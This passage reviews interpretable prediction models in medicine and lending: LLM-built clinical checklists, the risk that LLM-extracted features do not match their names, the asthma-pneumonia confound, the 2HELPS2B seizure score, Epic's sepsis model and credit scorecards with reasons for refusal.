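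Turning notes into named features can also discard useful information. *ClinStructor* (2025) uses a language model to convert notes into answers to a set of questions, and reports that the added control over the features often comes with lower performance. The system's final predictor is another language model, fine-tuned on the answers, so a doctor can see which questions it received but not how it combined the answers. One proposed remedy is to require numbers or fixed categories as answers, so a simple readable model could use them.

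### Writing the reasoning layer

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AgentScore, which uses a language model to propose the rules in a scoring system. The model receives a description of the task and summary statistics, but never an individual patient's record. It proposes rules in a fixed format, such as "respiratory rate at least 22" or "the ratio of these two measurements is above 3".

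Ordinary code tests each rule on patient data. It discards rules with an AUC below 0.60 on their own, as well as those that pick out nearly the same affected patients as a rule it has already kept. Another language model can reject medically implausible rules but can't add or change any. A third one assembles a checklist of at most six rules, each worth one point, and revises it using accuracy figures from the code. Finally, the code chooses the number of points that counts as high risk by maximising

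(share of affected patients flagged) − (share of unaffected patients flagged)

One resulting checklist predicts whether people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, will die within three years. A score of two points means high risk.

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Lung function has fallen at least 15% from its best in five years | 1 |
| Lung function is at most 50% of the expected value | 1 |
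| Lung function is at most 30% of the expected value | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |

The checklist is short enough to memorise, but the equal points are slightly misleading. Anyone at or below 30% also satisfies the 50% rule, so this single measurement is enough for a high-risk label. A reader who looks at each line separately could miss this.

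Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared methods on eight tasks drawn from hospital records, such as predicting death or a long stay.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, at most four questions deep | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk (scoring system) | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM (scoring system) | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 |
| Language model without the code's tests | 0.59 |

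Most of the accuracy came from testing the proposals on data. A language model working alone did worse than every established method, including Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM. The comparison is less fair to RiskSLIM than it looks, because the researchers limited it to points of −1, 0 and +1 to match AgentScore's format, and it can normally use larger numbers. AgentScore could also use changes in a measurement over time, while methods that don't handle such data received only the last value.

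Eighteen practising clinicians compared four of AgentScore's checklists with scoring systems from FasterRisk, assuming equal accuracy. They preferred AgentScore's checklists in 71% of comparisons for ease of use at the bedside and in 85% for similarity to the reasoning in medical guidelines. This is useful evidence that the rules look sensible to doctors, but the clinicians only gave opinions and did not have to apply the checklists or find mistakes in them.

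In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the whole reasoning layer as a Python program. The model receives statistics from the training data, along with thresholds that a language model suggests from its medical knowledge. It drafts a program that uses if-then branches or points, then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. The system saves every valid version and chooses one using validation data. If a hospital introduces a new test, the language model revises the old program instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading methods, with the clearest advantages when there are few patients or the outcome is rare. They tested the revision process only on a simulated change of features, which is much easier than the continual changes that Digital's engineers had to make to XCON.

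A hospital that reran such a system might also get different rules. AgentScore is designed to let the language model vary its proposals, and a large Rashomon set contains many rule sets with similar accuracy. On each of the eight tasks, AgentScore's AUC had a standard deviation of at most 0.03 across five splits of the data, but that doesn't imply that a rerun would produce the same rules.

In *Interestingness First Classifiers*, Sato (2025) measured how much a language model's preferences vary. He asked a small model 20 times to rank five features by how interesting it would be if each could predict whether an office was occupied. The average rank correlation between two answers was 0.615, meaning they put about 81% of feature pairs in the same order. Asking about two features at a time and counting the votes raised agreement to about 93%. "Interesting" is a vaguer criterion than medical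 relevance, so a clinical ranking may be more stable, but the order changed even with only five features.

### Whether the names match the values

AgentScore and Medical Heuristic Learning need a language model only to build the rules. The finished rules use recorded facts such as blood pressure, and a doctor can check them without knowing who or what wrote them. But BC-LLM and SNOW need a language model to read every new patient's notes. If the clinic added "Does the patient have a chronic cough?" to its points table, the language model's answer would be as opaque as a neural network's entry for "crackles".

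If a note mentions smoking, emphysema and an inhaler, but no cough, a language model asked whether the patient has a cough may still answer "yes" because people with emphysema often cough. The feature then partly measures lung disease, although its name refers to a symptom. This mistake could even improve the model's predictions and so raise its score on an accuracy test.

Feng and colleagues avoid one cause of leakage by never training the feature reader on the outcomes. They also prefer yes/no answers to graded ones, which leak more easily, but BC-LLM allows a probability when the language model is unsure. When shown a dog wearing rainbow-coloured wings and asked about vibrant feathers, the language model answered 0.5 and explained that the wings had bright colours but no feathers. Such an explanation can alert a person to an unusual case, but it is post hoc, and the language model may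 have reached its answer in some other way.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a large test of whether names written by a language model fit the features they describe. The features came from inside a neural network that had processed clinical trial records. For each feature, a language model saw six passages that activated it and six that didn't, and proposed two names. Another language model then received the names and twelve new passages, again six of each kind, and picked out the passages that fitted each name. The better name passed if it led to at most one error, or two errors of the same kind.

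Of the 11,082 names, 1,772 (16%) passed, and 181 led to no errors. The median F1 score was 0.600, lower than the 0.667 from selecting all twelve passages every time. F1 combines the share of selected passages that were correct with the share of correct passages that were selected. Naming a feature that a network has already formed is harder than answering a question a doctor has written, so a clinic's features should do better. The judge was also a language model, so some names may have failed because it made mistakes. Still, the low pass rate shows that a name can sound plausible without describing what the feature responds to.

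The mismatch can also come from a formula. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) describes patients by how similar their diagnosis codes are to groups such as "heart disease". For each code, the method rescales the similarities so that the closest group gets 1 and the most distant gets 0. If a code has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10 to three groups, the features become 1, 0.9 and 0, even though the code is not very similar to any of them. A reader who sees "heart disease: 0.9" may think that the patient probably has heart disease or has a severe case. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn against both readings.

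### Checking the language model's readings

Experts can audit a sample of the readings, as Huang and colleagues did by comparing them with existing records. An audit takes far less time than labelling every case, but the right sample depends on how common the feature is. If doctors find no errors in 100 randomly chosen notes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. But if only 2% of patients have the feature, those notes will include about two patients who have it, which is too few to estimate how often the model misses it. The doctors would need to check more notes from patients likely to have the feature.

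SNOW's checking model does a similar audit automatically. It can catch a misplaced decimal point or an inconsistent unit, but it may misunderstand a medical term in the same way as the model it checks. The clinicians who rated BC-LLM's features judged whether the questions seemed relevant to readmission, not whether the answers were right.

Builders can define some features in plain code. Anyone who reads Python can check how SNOW finds the highest value across biopsy samples, though the values still come from a language model. AgentScore explicitly defines every step from the recorded data to its rules. A rule counts as not satisfied, for instance, if a measurement is missing and the system can't reliably estimate it. A doctor may dislike this choice, since a missing test result doesn't prove that a patient is healthy, but can see it and ask for a change. Code can't easily replace a language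 model for features such as "complex medical history", which most need checking.

A builder can also ask the same question several times, or in different words, and send cases with conflicting answers to a person. Sato's experiment supports asking for simple comparisons and combining them, because the combined rankings were more stable. But repetition doesn't expose an error the language model makes every time, such as always inferring a cough from emphysema.

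### When experts' rules add little

Experts are an imperfect standard too. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how often memorable rare events occur, so an expert may write rules for cases that hardly ever arise. Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, looked for this effect in a model that predicted which customers would leave a company. Their study used no language model; an algorithm learned rules for customers who were likely to stay, and hand-written rules covered reasons for leaving, such as late payments.

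| Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned rules only | 75.15% |
| Learned rules and three hand-written ones | 90.05% |
| Eight hand-written rules | 92.90% |
| Learned rules and four hand-written ones | 94.00% |

Half of the hand-written rules were enough once the algorithm supplied the common patterns. Krukrubo and colleagues conclude that experts should handle exceptions instead of writing every rule. The evidence is weak because they used a single demonstration dataset, didn't identify who wrote the rules, and assumed the bias towards rare events without measuring it. A prediction also counted as correct only if the model chose the right explanation, and the available explanations changed with the rules, so the rows don't all report results for exactly the same task.

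The table also shows that the first three human rules raised accuracy by almost 15 points. A rule that hardly affects average accuracy may still be worth having. A clinic might keep a rule for a rare but fatal infection, much as it would accept many unnecessary X-rays to avoid missing a case of pneumonia.

### Familiar test data and few practising experts

Several of these experiments used public data, including the bird photographs and two large collections of American hospital records. A language model's training data may have included the photographs, or published analyses of the records. The builder wants the model's general medical knowledge, but remembered test cases would make the results look better than they would be in a new hospital. AgentScore reduces this risk by hiding individual records. Its developers also tested checklists built with one hospital's data on patients at another,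 and checklists built with British data on Canadian patients. Wang and colleagues used private notes, which are less likely to have been in the training data, but their sample was very small.

BC-LLM used GPT-4o-mini for most experiments, and AgentScore used GPT-5. Stronger language models have appeared since and may read notes more accurately and propose better features, but greater accuracy would not make them easier to inspect.

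Practising experts played only a small part in most of the tests. Four clinicians rated BC-LLM's features and eighteen compared AgentScore's checklists, but their ratings don't show whether doctors would notice a wrong value during a busy shift. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in the language model's readings and counting how many the doctors correct, with and without access to the original notes.

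## Observations from use in hospitals and lending

Hospitals and lenders have used models with named features for decades, and some have published their results. These reports describe problems that benchmarks miss, such as doctors who don't follow a score, or a model whose predictions depend on how earlier patients were treated. But hospitals rarely randomize which patients a model will help treat, and most reports of success come from the people who built the model.

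### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper, Rich Caruana and others used the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to build several kinds of model that predicted which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program learned if-then rules from the same records, including a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of death.

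The project's doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain why the records suggested the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose that 15 of every 100 asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, but they receive intensive care and only 8 die, while 11 of every 100 other patients die (the numbers are invented). The records contain only the actual death rates, so any accurate model will associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Its predictions are correct as long as asthmatic patients keep receiving intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that kept their death rate low. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't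 expose the problem, because the asthmatic patients among them had also received intensive care.

The neural network had probably learned this pattern too, along with others that nobody could see. The researchers judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

In 2015, Caruana and other colleagues fitted an additive model with pair terms to the same data. It was about as accurate as the old neural network, and it again gave asthma a protective effect. The rule had shown only the direction of the effect, while the additive model also showed its size and included a graph for every other feature. Caruana has pointed out that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because patients with them get care sooner.

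In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers edited this model with GAM Changer, a program for changing the curves of an additive model. Working with a physician on their team, they set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk. They call the edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. They also replaced a sudden rise in the age curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line, but caution that finding the true effect of age would require causal experiments.

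Deleting the asthma column and retraining would have been less safe than editing the finished model, because related features, such as wheezing, could have picked up part of asthma's effect. Editing leaves the other curves unchanged. But old records can't confirm that the edit is right. They contain the low death rate among asthmatic patients, so the edited model should fit them slightly worse, and nobody knows how many of those patients would have died at home.

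A reader without medical knowledge would probably have missed the error, because many features do lower risk and a small negative number beside "asthma" would not have looked wrong. The doctors noticed it because it contradicted what they already knew. If intensive care had only brought the asthmatic patients' death rate down to the average, the model would have shown no effect of asthma, and even a doctor might have overlooked that.

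### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

Many seizures in critically ill patients have no visible signs, so hospitals look for them with an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Monitoring can last for days and needs equipment and specialists that are often scarce. The 2HELPS2B scoring system helps doctors decide how long to continue monitoring. Struck, Ustun and colleagues built it from 5,427 recordings at three American hospitals, using Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM algorithm (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017).

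| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges, which may be very short seizures | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, whether recent or long ago | 1 |

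The predicted risk is 5% for 0 points, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for 1 to 5 points, and over 95% for 6 or 7.

Five of the six features in the 2HELPS2B seizure risk score require a trained person to read the EEG. The specialists who supplied the data had to pass a test on a standard vocabulary before using it. In *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, the score had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for clinical facts alone, so most of its accuracy comes from these readings.

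In the original data, 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819, only slightly below the 0.837 of a logistic regression with decimal weights and 21 variables, despite its simpler form. When Struck and colleagues limited logistic regression to the same format as 2HELPS2B, its AUC was 0.821, but its average calibration error was 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. This supports Ustun and Rudin's warning that rounding can harm calibration.

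Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested the score on the records of 2,111 other patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error 4.0%. The first hour of the EEG was enough to place patients in three groups:

| Score after one hour | Risk of a seizure within 72 hours | Recommended monitoring | Risk of missing a seizure |
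|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% |

The study used new patients, but several of the people who ran it had also developed the score. Because it used past records, it could not show whether doctors would follow the recommendations. It also did not estimate savings, which were left for later research.

Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, who did not develop the score, reported on its use at three campuses of the University of Texas Medical Branch in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025). In January 2025, they added a template to the EEG reports that gave the treating doctors each patient's score, risk and recommended monitoring time. They compared the two months before this change with the four months after it, including only patients who had at most 2 points and no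 seizures during monitoring.

| Score | Average monitoring before | Average monitoring after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a reduction of 22.5%, against a target of 30%. This matches the fall from the highest monthly average, 28 hours in December, to the lowest, 21.7 hours in February. Over the two full periods, the average for patients with at most 2 points fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15%. The reduction is about 19% after adjusting for the larger share of patients with 2 points in the later period. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the staff training and reminders that came with it.

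Doctors still monitored patients with a score of 0 for an average of 16 hours instead of one hour. Most of the low-scoring patients they monitored for more than a day were in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and their doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery. The developers had excluded such patients from their validation.

None of the 101 patients with low scores had a seizure during monitoring after the change. The 18 patients who had one all scored more than 2 points, so leaving them out of the comparison did not hide any seizures among low-scoring patients. But by the score's percentages, about 17 of the 101 should have had a seizure. The score therefore separated the patients well but seems to have overstated their risk, perhaps because these hospitals monitored less severely ill people. Valaparla and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have had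 seizures without visible signs after monitoring ended.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression on recorded features, a form people can read, but Epic did not publish the formula. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

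In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the chosen alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The trade publication Hospital Pharmacy Europe mistook the AUC figures for the percentage of sepsis cases that the model identified, which was 33% at that threshold.

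Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he said its analysis was not wrong. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of this model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

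Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, identify another likely fault, the model's use of antibiotics as a feature. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Suppose a doctor orders them at 2:00 pm, the model registers the order at 2:15 and raises an alert, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5:00. An accuracy test will count the alert as a warning almost three hours ahead, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

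Fahad Kamran and colleagues measured this effect at the University of Michigan in 2024. The model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis. When the researchers also removed predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, so the model did not help find patients whom the doctors had not yet noticed.

Publishing the formula would not have corrected the model's faults, which lay in its features (antibiotics), its labels (billing codes) and its training data (a poor fit to some hospitals). But secrecy made them harder to find. If the formula had been published, any doctor could have questioned the weight on antibiotics, as the pneumonia project's doctors had questioned the rule about asthma. Instead, outside researchers had to infer the problem from the model's errors, years after hospitals had begun to use it. Epic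 said in 2021 that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. If so, secrecy doesn't fully explain why those hospitals adopted the model without noticing its faults. Wong and colleagues observed in 2026 that hospitals often introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are much harder to read, and a hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. The 2026 study compared both versions across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

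This is close to a comparison of a readable form with an unreadable one in daily use, but it can't show that the trees caused the improvement. Epic had also addressed earlier problems with the model's method, and all four health systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients. The new version may also have had an advantage because it triggered alerts while the old one ran silently. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived.

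Even the new version produces many false alarms. To find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts. The score cutoff that identified 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a doctor who changes hospitals can't assume that a score of 30 means the same thing at both.

None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues had measured this in 2022, in a small randomised trial of the first version in a Cleveland emergency department. For 285 patients, staff saw the model's warning and a pharmacist received a notification, while another 313 patients received standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. A model with mediocre accuracy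 can therefore help if somebody acts on its warnings. The trial compared a warning with no warning, so it can't show whether a more readable model would have helped more.

### Credit scorecards and reasons for refusal

American lenders that turn down an applicant must give the specific main reasons if the applicant asks, and many include them in the refusal letter. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Lenders have long met this requirement with scorecards, which assign points that usually come from a logistic regression.

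The builder divides each feature into ranges and counts how many past borrowers in each range repaid. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repayment, a range is worth roughly

points = (20 / ln 2) · ln(share of repayers in the range / share of defaulters in the range)

Suppose 10% of people who repaid had used more than 80% of their credit card limit, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. The ratio is 1/4, so this range is worth −40 points. The regression then adjusts the points to avoid double-counting evidence from overlapping features.

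In an invented scorecard, everyone starts with 600 points, which stands for odds of 30 to 1 that the person will repay, and the lender requires 560. One applicant has these points:

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of card limit used | −40 | +15 | +40 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | −49 | +12 | +20 |
| Credit history of over ten years | +15 | +3 | +15 |

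The total is 526, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, so the lender rejects the application. One method in the regulation's official commentary is to list the features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average applicant. The missed payment then comes first, with a gap of 61 points, and the card balance second, with 55. If the lender compared the applicant with the best possible points instead, the balance would come first, with a gap of 80 points, and the missed payment second, with 69. Even for a fully readable model, the order of the reasons depends on which comparison the lender chooses.

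The reasons follow from the actual calculation, whereas a lender with a black box needs a post-hoc method to produce them. But the law doesn't require lenders to publish the points. The most widely used American credit score comes from the Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO, which keeps its formula secret. An applicant can learn that a high balance lowered the score but can't check by how much.

In 2018, FICO and several universities held a competition on explaining credit decisions. According to *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), the task was to build a complicated black box for a dataset of past loan applications and then explain how it worked. One team, which included Rudin, submitted a readable model instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes this entry and reports that it was as accurate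 as other models. The model groups related features into small subscales, computes a risk for each, and combines these into a final risk. An applicant or loan officer can use an online tool to follow the calculation or see similar past cases.

The entry received a recognition award from FICO, but the main prize went to a team from IBM, which had also used an algorithm that learns short rules. The competition is good evidence that this dataset didn't require a black box, but weaker evidence that the explanations would help borrowers. According to FICO, the judges scored how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took to go through them. No applicants or loan officers took part, and no lender made a decision with the models.

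In 2018, FICO presented its research on using explainable AI to develop transparent scorecards more effectively. The scorecard remains the final model, so a lender can still read the reasons for a refusal from the points.

Some features in the competition weren't transparent either. One of the most useful, "external risk estimate", summarized other risk indicators using a formula that the dataset didn't include. With a model that uses this estimate, applicants can see exactly how much it lowered their score, but not what they did to get a bad estimate.
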